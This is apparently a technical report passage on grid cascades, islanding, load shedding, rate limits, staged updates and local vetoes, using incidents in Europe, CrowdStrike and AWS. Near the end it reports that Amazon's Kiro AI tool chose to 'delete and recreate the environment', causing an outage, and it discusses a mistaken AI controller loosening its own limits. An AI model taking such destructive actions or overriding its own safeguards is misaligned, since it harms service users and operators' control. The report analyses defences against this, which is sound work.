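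At 02:26, relays disconnected two of the transformers that link the country's 400-kilovolt grid to its 110-kilovolt grid. Staff reconnected both by 02:52. One disconnected again at 02:59 and the other at 03:34, and this time attempts to reconnect them failed. At 04:59 the two grids separated completely. The 400-kilovolt grid stayed live, but all the country's customers depended on the 110-kilovolt grid, which lost about 485 MW of demand.

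Excessive voltage across the region can explain this cascade without a fast feedback loop, because it exposed every transformer's relay to the same trigger. The operator had no shunt reactors, while Spain had reactors that its operators could not connect in time. Planners also had a security analysis that predicted excessive voltage at every 400-kilovolt node in the country, but it classed the grid as N-1 secure because line flows were acceptable.

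The panel recommended that North Macedonia develop a protection strategy for the whole system, separate from the protection of individual assets. The transformer relays had protected expensive equipment from high voltage, but no device had been assigned to protect the system as a whole.

### AI controllers with the same local rule

The investigation did not attribute the Iberian blackout to AI. What follows is inference about AI controllers that respond to local conditions in similar ways.

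Suppose a company trains an AI controller to run a 50 MW solar plant and rewards the controller for earning money and avoiding damage. At r = 0.2, the plant absorbs 10 megavars at full output. Disconnecting one such plant hardly changes the voltage on a large grid, so a controller trained in a simulation with one plant would learn that disconnecting is a cheap and safe response to high voltage. If 50 plants used the same controller, they could all disconnect within seconds, and the grid would lose 500 megavars of absorption. That is more than three times the 150 megavars of the reactor that North Macedonia has ordered to control its voltage.

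Copies of one controller would also tend to disconnect at nearly the same voltage, which makes n, and therefore λ, large. Using different controllers would help only if they disconnected at sufficiently different voltages. With ordinary relays, an engineer can list the settings and add up how many megawatts would disconnect at each voltage. A learned controller may have no such setting, so the company would have to simulate the whole fleet together on a grid whose voltage responds to the fleet's actions.

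The controllers' response to prices needs the same test. If many plants cut output at once because the price fell, they would also stop absorbing reactive power, as the Spanish plants did in the minute before the first large loss. A limit on how fast each plant may change its output would give other equipment time to compensate.

Local control can also prevent this kind of cascade. A plant that absorbs more reactive power whenever its own voltage rises also helps limit the voltage at neighbouring plants, even without information about them. Designers still have to keep several such plants from overcorrecting together. The first oscillation that day shows that power electronics can destabilise a grid without any AI.

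More AI in the control room might not have helped much. A system that responded only to the current voltage would have disconnected reactors during the oscillations, just as the operators did. A few minutes later, the reactors had to be reconnected quickly, which an ordinary automatic switch can do without AI.

The panel's advice to investigate everyday disconnections may be the easiest part to apply to AI. A single plant that disconnects for no good reason barely affects the grid, but if a hundred other plants run the same software, they may have the same fault. Investigating the first disconnection could reveal that fault, provided the plant recorded what its controller measured and did.

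## Splitting the grid and shedding load

When the lines to France disconnected on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal collapsed while the rest of Europe kept its power. Islanding, which means separating part of a grid so that it runs on its own generation, can keep a cascade from crossing a border. The island must then balance supply and demand within seconds. If it is short of power, load shedding is often the only remedy fast enough.

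### Choosing where to cut

Engineers can design a split in advance. A planned split has four steps:

1. Detect the instability. If the generators in one region start to pull ahead of those in another, the phase angle between the regions widens until they can no longer stay synchronized. Relays or time-stamped sensors track that angle.
2. Choose the cut. Generators that still move together belong in the same island. The best border usually carries little power, because whatever was crossing it becomes a shortage on one side and a surplus on the other.
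3. Open every line on the border at almost the same moment. Any line that stayed closed would take on the flow of all the others.
4. Balance each island, by shedding load where power is short and cutting generation where there is too much.

In an unplanned separation, relays open lines one after another, and nobody chooses where the grid splits. The split is often in a bad place, where the most power was crossing, because lines carrying large transfers between regions are the most likely to overload.

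All the separations described below were unplanned. They show whether islands can survive, but they are weaker evidence about planned islanding, which could start from a smaller imbalance.

### The first few seconds

The formula for a whole grid also gives the initial rate at which an island's frequency changes:

rate of change of frequency = ΔP × f / (2 × H × S)

ΔP is now the island's shortage or surplus of power, S is the combined rating of its generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and H is their inertia constant in seconds. The normal frequency is still f. ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) includes generators without spinning mass in S, so H falls as they replace spinning machines. It projected a steady decline in H from 2025 to 2040.

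Suppose a 50-hertz island has 10,000 MVA of generators with H = 4 seconds, and it loses 1,000 MW of imports:

1,000 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 10,000) = 0.625 hertz per second

If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. Load-shedding relays have to act at about that point, and they need perhaps a tenth of a second to measure the frequency reliably. The circuit breakers take up to another tenth to open. If the relays disconnect 600 MW of demand at 49 hertz and another 600 MW at 48.6, the sequence is:

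| Time after separation | Frequency | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50 hertz | The island is 1,000 MW short |
| 1.6 seconds | 49 hertz | The first relays respond |
| 1.8 seconds | 48.88 hertz | The shortage falls to 400 MW |
| 2.9 seconds | 48.6 hertz | The second group of relays responds |
| 3.1 seconds | 48.55 hertz | The island has 200 MW to spare, and the frequency starts to rise |

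A real island would do somewhat better, because generators raise their output and motors draw less power as they slow down. Relays shed load in stages because they measure only the frequency, not the shortage itself. If they disconnected 2,000 MW at once, the frequency would climb as fast as it had been falling.

Because the relays act locally, this defence still works when communications fail.

### Europe in three pieces, 4 November 2006

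At 21:38 on 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz began switching off a 380-kilovolt line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Its staff had assumed from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still be N-1 secure, but according to UCTE's *Final Report* on the disturbance, it was not.

The switching pushed more than 600 MW onto another line, which connected E.ON Netz to its neighbour RWE. The relay at RWE's end was set to trip at 2,100 amps and the one at E.ON's end at 3,000. E.ON's operators did not know about the lower setting, although RWE maintained that it had told them.

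As the current rose, E.ON's operators tried to reduce it by joining two busbars, the conductors that connect the lines in a substation. They expected the current to fall by about 80 amps, but again they hadn't calculated the effect. It rose by 67 amps, and the line tripped two seconds later. The equipment did what the operators ordered, so the error was in the command. Within another 15 seconds, the European grid had split into three islands.

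| Island | Imbalance | Extreme frequency | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 8,940 MW short | About 49 hertz | About 17,000 MW of load shedding, plus 1,600 MW of pumps |
| North-east | More than 10,000 MW too much | About 51.4 hertz | About 6,200 MW of wind power disconnected |
| South-east | About 770 MW short | About 49.7 hertz | No load shedding needed |

The western island shed nearly twice as much demand as the split alone required, because about 10,900 MW of its generation had also disconnected. Most of that generation was in small units on local networks. The rules generally required these units to stay connected only down to 49.5 hertz, whereas large power stations had to stay connected down to 47.5. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency within about 11 seconds. Operators then started 16,800 MW of reserves, nearly all they had, and the frequency returned to normal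 by about 22:25.

The north-eastern island was in greater danger. The loss of wind power helped at first by bringing the frequency down to about 50.3 hertz. But the turbines reconnected automatically once the local voltage and frequency were acceptable, and from 22:13 the frequency rose again. Polish and Czech power stations cut their output to compensate. Power then flowed east from the German wind farms, loading one Czech line to 140% of its limit. UCTE judged another split to be a real danger.

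Operators rejoined the islands after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions across Europe in under two hours. More than 15 million households had lost power. UCTE, an association of the operators involved, credited their automatic defences with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. The frequency recordings support this for the western island, but in the north-east automatic reconnection nearly reversed the defences' early success.

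### Two islands with the same imbalance, 8 January 2021

The next large split began at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia. The Balkans were warm and partly on holiday while western Europe was cold, so a lot of power was flowing north-west. At 14:04:25 a relay opened an overloaded coupler, a switch that joined two busbars at the substation. The power shifted to other equipment, which also tripped, and in less than a minute the European grid had split in two.

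According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), Croatia's grid operator had modelled the two busbars as a single point, so its automatic security calculations could not simulate the loss of the coupler between them. Staff had received alarms about the high flow through the coupler and were discussing what to do when it tripped.

The north-western island was short of 5,800 MW, and the south-eastern island had a surplus of the same size. The frequency fell at 0.06 hertz per second in the north-west and rose at 0.3 hertz per second in the south-east. The formula therefore gives a value of H × S about five times as large for the north-western island as for the south-eastern one.

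The frequency there never fell below 49.74 hertz, well above the usual threshold for cutting off ordinary customers. Industrial customers in France and Italy, whose contracts allowed for interruptions, reduced their demand by about 1,700 MW. Direct-current links from Scandinavia and Britain supplied up to 595 MW more, and generators raised their output. By 14:09 the frequency was within about 0.1 hertz of normal, according to PSE's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021).

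In the south-eastern island, the frequency peaked at 50.6 hertz. A protection scheme in Turkey disconnected 975 MW of generation, which prevented a local blackout and helped slow the rise. Across the whole grid, only 296 MW of demand disconnected without a contract to do so. Operators rejoined the two islands at 15:08, 63 minutes after the split.

CEENERGYNEWS attributes the better outcome partly to lessons from 2006 and the binding European rules that followed. That may be right, but the shortage was also about a third smaller than in 2006. Small generators were still a weakness, since about 5,200 MW of generation disconnected, some of it in breach of national rules.

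Later that year, the grids of Spain and Portugal kept running through about an hour of separation from the rest of the continent, though some customers lost power. They can therefore run as an island, at least when they separate in better condition than they did in 2025. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) again stresses keeping generators on local networks connected.

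### A Czech island that lasted 780 milliseconds

On 4 July 2025, a large area of the Czech Republic, including much of Prague's supply, separated from the rest of the grid with too little generation to stay powered. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

Ten of the country's 400-kilovolt lines were out of service for planned upgrades. The grid was still N-1 secure, but only just. Simulations showed that if a line called V411 failed, a smaller line called V208 would be at 98.2% of its capacity. At 11:51:08 a conductor on V411 broke. Less than a minute later, a stuck valve began to shut down a local power station, so the area had to import more power. By 11:59, V208 was at 143% of its capacity.

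At 11:59:44 the operator switched V208 off. The two remaining connections to the rest of the grid tripped within about three seconds, leaving the area as an island. The island was about 1,800 MW short of power, and its frequency fell at up to 3.5 hertz per second. At that rate, it would pass 49 hertz in 0.3 seconds and 47.5 hertz in 0.7. The island collapsed within 780 milliseconds, and about 2,300 MW of demand was lost. All customers had power again by 17:35.

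ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) confirms that load shedding could not have saved the island. European rules call for relays to shed about 45% of demand by the time the frequency falls to 48 hertz. The shortage was more than two-thirds of the island's demand, so the relays could not have shed enough even if they had acted instantly.

Shedding load before the separation might have worked. Bringing V208 from 143% down to 100% meant cutting its flow by 30%. If the flows on the other connections had fallen in proportion, this would have required about

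0.30 × 1,800 = 540 MW

of load shedding, less than a quarter of what the blackout cut off. This is a rough estimate and not a finding of the panel, but the operator had nearly eight minutes in which to act. Switching off V208 protected the line and moved its power onto connections that were already overloaded.

### When shedding load raises the voltage

Load shedding addresses a shortage of power. It can also help when voltage is too low, because less current flows through the lines when fewer customers are connected. When voltage is too high, shedding load tends to make the problem worse.

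Suppose ten lines carry 550 MW each to a region, and each absorbs as much reactive power as it produces, about 57 megavars. Shedding 10% of the region's demand cuts the flow on each line to 495 MW. Absorption depends on the square of the current, so it falls by 19%, which leaves about 11 extra megavars per line and 110 in total. If the disconnected customers had been drawing another 110 megavars, the region now has about 220 too many. The effect on voltage is roughly

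fractional rise in voltage = extra reactive power / short-circuit power

where short-circuit power measures how firmly the grid holds the voltage at that point. With a short-circuit power of 5,000 MVA, the voltage rises by 4.4%, or from 400 to about 418 kilovolts. The rise is larger if many generators have already disconnected, since they supply much of the short-circuit power.

In Spain, load shedding began when the voltage was already too high, and Texas RE's *Iberian Peninsula Blackout Report* describes it as coming too late. The arithmetic implies that shedding load raised the voltage further, but not by how much. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) recommends modernising defence plans to handle fast changes in voltage.

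A load-shedding scheme could check the voltage before choosing which customers to disconnect. A relay could avoid disconnecting circuits that absorb a lot of reactive power, or a reactor could switch on as the load is disconnected. Neither measure would help if the generators had already gone offline.

### Simulated ways to stop a coupled cascade

Load shedding can also spread a failure to another network by cutting power to equipment that the grid needs, as it did to gas plants in Texas. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, studied this problem by simulating a power grid and the communication network that controlled it, each with 500 nodes. A communication node failed if it lost power, and a power node failed if it lost contact with a control centre.

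The first policy tested was a simple one that made the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve every overloaded line. It could not save the grid when more than 10% of the nodes failed at the start. The policy sometimes cut power to communication nodes, so generators lost their control signals and failed too. The whole communication network used only a ten-thousandth of the grid's power, so cutting it off barely reduced demand.

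Their improved policy first identifies the nodes that have lost every path to a generator or control centre and removes them from the calculation. It then finds the smallest cuts that relieve the lines while keeping every remaining communication node supplied. In many of their tests, the policy served nearly as much demand as an isolated grid could have after the same failures.

The policy depends on the control centre knowing which nodes have failed and on its orders arriving before more lines trip, which are generous assumptions. The model also leaves out the swings in frequency and voltage that follow sudden load shedding, and assumes that wide-area control keeps local relays from reacting to them. In the Czech island, the whole process would have had to take less than 780 milliseconds. The policy seems more useful for deciding beforehand which circuits to protect, or for the several minutes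 in which overloaded lines heat up.

La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018), in *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, simulated almost the opposite of islanding. They used the 2010 dependency model, in which any fragment outside a network's core fails. After each round of failures, they reconnected each fragment of one network to its core with probability γ. If a reconnected fragment had several nodes, they gave it two new connections to make it less likely to break off again.

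In one pair of networks with about three links per node, removing 20% of nodes destroyed both networks when γ was 0. When γ was 1, they survived until about 80% of nodes were gone. At any γ below 1, the final collapse was still sudden, although it started from a smaller core. When one network had fewer links per node than the other, reconnection worked best in that network because it fragmented more easily.

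This strategy requires spare links and enough time to connect them before the failure returns to the other network. La Rocca and colleagues applied it to only one network, and suggested communications because reconnecting them is faster and cheaper than reconnecting a power grid. The European split of 2006 supports that choice. Operators began trying to rejoin the western and north-eastern islands at 22:34 but did not succeed until 22:47, because the lines kept tripping when the two frequencies were too far apart. A data network could avoid this kind of delay because it can reroute traffic without synchronizing generators.

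### What an island needs

The size of the imbalance relative to the island explains much of the difference between islands that held and islands that failed.

| Island | Imbalance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South-east Europe, 2006 | Short of about 3% of demand | Survived without load shedding |
| Western Europe, 2006 | Short of about 5% of demand | Survived with heavy load shedding |
| North-east Europe, 2006 | Surplus of about 17% of generation | Survived, narrowly |
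| Italy, 2003 | Short of about a quarter of demand | Collapsed after two and a half minutes |
| Czech Republic, 2025 | Short of more than two-thirds of demand | Collapsed in under a second |
| Wyoming, 2025 | Surplus of more than three-quarters of generation | Collapsed within six seconds |

Six cases are too few to establish a safe limit, particularly since Italy's power stations disconnected earlier than they should have. But an island needs enough local generation that load shedding can make up the shortfall, and its generators have to stay connected while the frequency is abnormal. If the island starts with more generation than demand, some of its power stations must be able to reduce output quickly.

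An island also needs its own voltage control. In Wyoming, the voltage had collapsed before the separation was complete, so matching generation to demand would not have been enough. In Spain, high voltage was disconnecting the generators the island needed. Equipment that absorbs or supplies reactive power has to be inside the island, because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances.

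Communications matter most after the first few seconds of a split. In 2006, the relays stabilised the western island before any operator knew that Europe had split. Operators then needed working links to coordinate reserves and rejoin the islands. Those links should have backup power and should not pass only through equipment on the other side of the cut. This recommendation is an inference, drawn more from the dependency models than from these splits.

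The cut also has to come early, while both sides still have stable voltage and most of their generators. Even the unplanned split of 2006 was quick enough to spare equipment from the mechanical forces that arise when regions fall out of step. But a cut that comes too early can split a grid that would have recovered by itself, creating an imbalance where there was none.

### When the AI controller is at fault

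None of these islands contained an AI controller known to be at fault, so the effect of a faulty one can only be inferred. Opening power lines stops a disturbance that travels along them, but it leaves data links and shared software in place. If the same faulty AI model runs batteries on both sides, both islands still have the fault.

The same error also does more damage in a smaller grid. Suppose a controller wrongly switches off 500 MW of batteries. Based on measurements in 2021, H × S for the north-western European island was about 2.4 million megawatt-seconds, so the frequency there would fall by about 0.005 hertz per second. In the 10,000 MVA island, where H × S is 40,000 megawatt-seconds, it would fall by about 0.3 hertz per second, or roughly 60 times as fast. Load shedding could cover the loss once, but if the controller kept reducing supply, there would eventually be no customers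 left for the relays to disconnect.

The separation itself can also cause a controller to respond wrongly. Ordinary programs that adjust generators normally regulate both the frequency and the scheduled exchange of power with neighbouring grids. If an exporting region becomes an island, its exports fall to zero, and the program may raise generation to restore them even though the island already has too much. In 2006 some operators prevented this by switching their programs to respond only to frequency. An AI controller trained only on a connected grid would need a similar mode and a reliable way to tell when to use it.

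Choosing where to split the grid is a different job, and AI might do parts of it well. In 2006, simulations run afterwards showed that joining the busbars would raise the current, so a program that ran such a calculation first could have warned the operators. But a program using Croatia's model in 2021 would have missed the same risk the staff missed, because the model didn't include the coupler. A faulty controller could also mistake a harmless swing for instability and split a healthy grid, or use old measurements and split the grid along a border that 5,000 MW is crossing.

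An AI system could propose borders every half hour, before any emergency, along with the expected imbalance on each side, and engineers could check the proposals against a separate model. Local relays could then open the lines only when they detected the regions falling out of step. The relays that shed load should keep fixed settings that the AI system cannot change, because they may have less than two seconds to correct the imbalance from a badly chosen split.

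## Rate limits and staged changes

A rate limit caps how much a controller may change, or how many commands it may issue, in a given time. It works earlier than load shedding and islanding, which deal with an imbalance that already exists. The controller can still be wrong, but its error grows slowly enough for someone to notice and stop it.

The simplest rate limit caps how fast a set point may move. If a battery may change its output by only 0.5 MW per minute, a 10 MW change takes 20 minutes. The panel on the Iberian blackout made a similar recommendation, to smooth out fast changes in power plants' output.

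Engineers can also cap how many devices may change at once. In February 2017 an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from its storage service but mistyped part of the command and removed more than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. A limit of, say, 2% of the servers at a time would have limited the damage, whether a person or an AI system had made the mistake.

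Random delays help when many devices respond to the same signal. If a cheap electricity tariff starts at midnight, each car charger can wait a different length of time so they don't all switch on together. In a staged release, a software update goes to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if the first group keeps working.

### How much can go wrong before anyone notices

Suppose that 500 controllers share an error that makes them all cut their output. Each may move by 0.5 MW per minute, and operators notice and stop them after 4 minutes. The exposure, meaning the most power the error can remove in that time, is

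500 × 0.5 × 4 = 1,000 MW

If each controller may instead jump by 10 MW at once, the exposure is

500 × 10 = 5,000 MW

and noticing the error sooner makes no difference, because all the power has already gone.

In general, N controllers that may each move at a rate r will have moved by N × r × T after a time T. The grid can absorb this only if it has enough fast reserve, R, to replace the missing power, so

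N × r × T < R

N × r is the total permitted rate. The rule is therefore that the total permitted rate multiplied by the detection time must stay below the reserve. Dividing R by N × r gives the longest detection time a grid can afford. For the same 500 controllers, which can together move 250 MW per minute, it comes to:

| Grid | Approximate sudden loss it plans for | Longest affordable detection time |
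|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 500 MW | 2 minutes |
| Great Britain | 1,800 MW | 7 minutes |
| Texas | 2,800 MW | 11 minutes |
| Continental Europe | 3,000 MW | 12 minutes |

These times are optimistic because they assume the whole reserve is available. A grid with just enough reserve to replace its largest power station cannot cover that loss and the controllers' error at the same time. T must also include the time to find the faulty controllers and stop them.

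There is little public evidence on how long that would take. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a case from cloud computing in which an AI agent diagnosed a fault in Amazon's Kiro coding service 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. In that time, the 500 controllers could have moved about 3,400 MW, more than operators plan for on any grid in the table. An engineer still had to decide what to do after the diagnosis. The example comes from a team describing its own success, so other diagnoses may well be slower. Grid operators would see the frequency fall within seconds, but they might not know whose controllers were responsible.

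Some errors set off no alarm, such as slowly adding load until a grid is no longer N-1 secure. A per-minute limit won't help if nobody notices the error for a month, but a cap on the total change would. If no controller may move more than 2 MW from its approved schedule without a separate check, 500 controllers can shift at most 1,000 MW unchecked, however long the error lasts.

### Random delays for British car chargers

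In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require a private charger to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charger must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. The delay applies to reductions as well as increases, which makes sense because a sudden fall in demand also disturbs the grid.

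Suppose 100,000 chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, respond to the same price signal. Without a delay, they add 700 MW of demand at once, more than the sudden loss of supply Ireland plans for. With delays of up to 10 minutes, demand rises by about 70 MW per minute, and with delays of up to 30 minutes, by about 23 MW per minute. Demand still eventually rises by 700 MW if nobody intervenes, but if the price signal was wrong and someone corrects it after 4 minutes, about 280 MW has switched on with the 10-minute limit and 93 MW with the 30-minute limit.

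The owner of a charger may cancel the delay, for instance to charge a car in a hurry. Some companies took this to mean that an owner could turn the delay off permanently. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on replacing the rules, proposed limiting each override to one charging session. It also proposed similar delays for heat pumps and home batteries. BEAMA, a trade association for manufacturers, objects to delays for home heating and wants chargers to use them only where there is a real risk that too many will switch on together.

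Another exception, which matters more for AI, is that the proposed rules would not apply the random delay when a device is following instructions from a load controller, a company that adjusts many customers' appliances remotely. This is reasonable because such a company may need a fast response or may already be spreading out its commands. But an AI system that commands 100,000 chargers could mistakenly adjust them all at once, and the delay built into each charger would not prevent this.

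The government plans to deal with this by licensing load controllers. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) confirms that licensees will have to consider how their instructions could affect the electricity system and check their data for irregularities. Some companies objected that they cannot see conditions on the grid and should not have to answer for every harmful effect. The Department replied that the duty covers foreseeable risks and reasonable steps to reduce them. Companies will not need a licence until March 2028.

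### An update that went everywhere at once

The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 shows what can happen without staged release. CrowdStrike's security software compares activity on a computer with patterns that may indicate an attack, and the company sends out new patterns in small, frequent updates. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern with 21 fields, for which the software on each computer supplied only 20 values.

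Since February, the software had defined 21 fields but received only 20 values. In the tests and the first few updates, the 21st field accepted any value, so the software never tried to read one. On 19 July, an update required a specific value in that field. The software tried to read the missing 21st value, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the update because it, too, was designed for 21 values.

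In a preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) explained that it had released the update because the tests in March had gone well, it trusted the checker, and earlier updates had worked. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working.

CrowdStrike now sends each of these updates to a test group and then to successively larger groups. It waits at each stage to collect data, and can withdraw the update if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where to install it. If the first group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Computers crashed soon after receiving the file, so even a short wait would probably have revealed the fault before the update went further.

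A company could release updates to AI controllers in the same stages, although the faulty update was not an AI model. The number of sites in each stage should depend on the grid's reserve. A 2 MW battery that wrongly switches from supplying power to drawing it causes a swing of 4 MW, so Great Britain's grid could absorb about 450 such failures at once, and Ireland's about 125.

Staged release would probably work less well for AI controllers than it would have for CrowdStrike, because the controllers' errors may take longer to appear. A new model that fails only in extreme cold could pass every stage in a mild month. Other faults, such as voltage swings caused by controllers reacting to one another, appear only when enough controllers run together, so engineers need to watch the later stages as closely as the first.

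### Two programs that collided at Amazon

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 began when two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the start at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on the 19th, which was 2:48 a.m. on the 20th at the affected data centres in northern Virginia. AWS attributes the failure to a flaw in its automation and does not mention AI.

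DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services need. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic to the database, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that the system can survive the loss of one. That night, they collided as follows:

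1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the latest plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

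This removed every address for DynamoDB's main connection point in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the fault had already spread.

Servers that customers were already renting kept running, but AWS could not start new ones because the program that manages its physical servers uses DynamoDB to check on each one. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many servers to register again that registrations expired before it could finish, and each expiry added more work to the queue. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program. By 5:28 a.m. the program had registered every server.

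New servers then started before their network connections were ready. Load balancers divide traffic among servers and stop using any that fail a health check. Because of the connection delays, healthy equipment alternately failed and passed these checks, so the load balancers kept removing it and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36.

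The trouble also affected Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, and Connect, which runs call centres. Some people calling those centres heard busy tones or silence. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., but AWS did not finish repairing some customers' data warehouses until 4:05 the next morning.

During the outage, the program that managed the servers stopped issuing commands, but servers already in use continued to operate safely. The health checks kept running but issued wrong commands that removed working equipment from service. AWS was better prepared for systems that stopped responding than for systems that gave wrong answers. Its customer support site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if it failed to respond, but the system returned invalid answers instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

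AWS announced two new limits. One caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger the automatic response. The other slows incoming work to the system that distributes network settings when that system's queue grows too long. AWS also turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw and add protections against incorrect plans. It did not say whether these protections include a cap on how many addresses one change can delete. Such a cap would probably have prevented the outage, because the clean-up deleted all the addresses at once.

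An AI tool was involved in a much smaller failure at AWS that December. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro, which can act for its user, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames an engineer's overly broad permissions, calls the AI's involvement a coincidence, and says the failure affected one cost-reporting service in one region. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems. A cap on how much of a live service one command may delete would have applied to both the engineer and the AI tool.

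### What limits do not slow, and what they slow too much

Rate limits on controllers do not slow a physical cascade that has already begun. In Spain, relays disconnected the plants, and a cap on how fast the plants' set points could change would not have prevented those disconnections. Rate limits can keep a cascade from starting, but they can't replace load shedding once one is under way.

Software can limit its load by rejecting requests, but a power line cannot reduce its current without pushing it onto other lines. AWS stopped its server manager from overloading this way, which inconvenienced customers but gave the program time to catch up.

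Limits can also delay a correct action. Suppose an island loses 1,000 MW of supply and its frequency will reach 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. If each of the 500 controllers can raise battery output by at most 0.5 MW per minute, together they can add only about 7 MW in that time. Without the limit, the batteries could replace much of the lost power before any customer had to be disconnected.

The usual answer is to set a separate, faster limit for emergencies. The British rules do something similar, exempting chargers from the random delay while they are providing fast response to the grid. But if an AI controller is allowed to declare the emergency itself, a mistaken controller can loosen its own limit. It would be safer for each device to switch to the faster limit only when its own meter shows an abnormal frequency, and only for changes that help correct it. For example, a battery could quickly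 supply more power when the frequency was low, but could not suddenly draw more. A faulty meter could still cause a mistake, though separate meters are less likely to fail together than copies of one AI model.

AWS's limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove involves a similar compromise. If a whole data centre really fails, the load balancer could keep sending traffic to failed servers. The limit is worthwhile if the delay in removing those servers does less harm than false alarms that remove too much capacity.

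Delays can even make a correct command wrong. The first Enactor did damage because it was so slow that its check was out of date by the time it acted. A battery that takes 20 minutes to carry out an order could have the same problem if the grid's needs change after five minutes. Controllers that act slowly should check conditions again before each step and drop an old command when a newer one arrives. The UK consultation recommends a version of this for remotely controlled appliances, which should cancel their scheduled commands after a power cut and wait for new ones.

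### Limiting the sum

A limit on each device does not limit their combined effect. If the fleet grows from 500 controllers to 2,000, its exposure over 4 minutes rises from 1,000 to 4,000 MW, even though each controller stays within the same 0.5 MW limit. AWS's new cap has the same weakness because it applies to each load balancer separately. If many load balancers respond to the same false alarm, together they could remove a lot of capacity.

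The remedy is to start with the total. If Great Britain has 1,800 MW of reserve available and needs 4 minutes to stop an error, the total permitted rate must stay below

1,800 / 4 = 450 MW per minute

If 500 controllers share the total limit equally, each is allowed 0.9 MW per minute. With 2,000 controllers, each is allowed 0.225 MW per minute. A company could also divide the total unevenly, so that sites with urgent work can ramp faster while others wait. The program that enforces the total should be separate from the AI controller, or one fault could disable both.

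A company can set a rate limit for its own fleet, but it can't see what its competitors are doing. If five companies each keep to 450 MW per minute and all respond to the same faulty price, together they could move 9,000 MW in 4 minutes. Only the grid operator or a regulator could divide a combined limit among them.

Britain may be able to set rate limits through the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies connected to the transmission grid. Licensed load controllers will have to join the code, but the Department has let the bodies that maintain the industry's codes decide which requirements should apply. The 300 MW threshold in the planned licence rules concerns cyber security and does not cap how fast a company may shift its customers' demand.

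A cap on the total would also slow useful changes. The British government wants 10,000 to 12,000 MW of flexible demand from homes and businesses by 2030. At 450 MW per minute, moving 10,000 MW would take about 22 minutes. That is fast enough for charging cars overnight but far too slow for replacing a failed power station, so any cap would need a separate allowance for emergency response.

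## Local veto over control commands

A local veto lets a device, program or person near the equipment refuse a command from elsewhere. It can stop a wrong command, whereas a rate limit only slows it. Google's cooling system for data centres has a local veto in the local controls, which check each of the AI's commands.

A veto that must be fast can use only a few measurements. Checking a command against the state of the whole grid takes longer, so it is possible only when the command can be delayed.

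| Form of veto | Usual time needed | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock or protection relay | Thousandths to tenths of a second | One or two measurements on the equipment itself |
| Checking program | Thousandths of a second to a few seconds | Whether the command would push equipment past its limits |
| Grid simulation | Seconds to minutes | Flows and voltages across the grid, including after a further failure |
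| Human approval | Minutes or longer | Whether the command makes sense, given facts that may not be in the data |

### Interlocks and relays

An interlock makes a command impossible to carry out unless some condition holds. For example, many substation switches cannot safely interrupt a current, so an interlock keeps them closed until a circuit breaker has cut the current. Engineers can build the interlock with a mechanical bolt or by running the switch's control wire through a contact on the breaker. Software cannot override the wired version, because the circuit that moves the switch is incomplete until the breaker opens.

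In 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped a step and opened a switch that was still carrying current. An interlock that held the switch closed until the current had another path would probably have prevented the arc and the blackout that followed. It would work equally well against an AI controller that skipped the same step, because it depends on the position of the equipment, regardless of who sent the command.

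A relay, by contrast, acts only after the command has taken effect. It protects the equipment but not necessarily the grid, as in 2003, when relays mistook overloads for short circuits.

Interlocks can also block a needed command, as when an automatic device stopped Swiss operators from reconnecting a line before the 2003 Italian blackout. Blocking the reconnection was reasonable, but after a veto somebody still has to find a better action.

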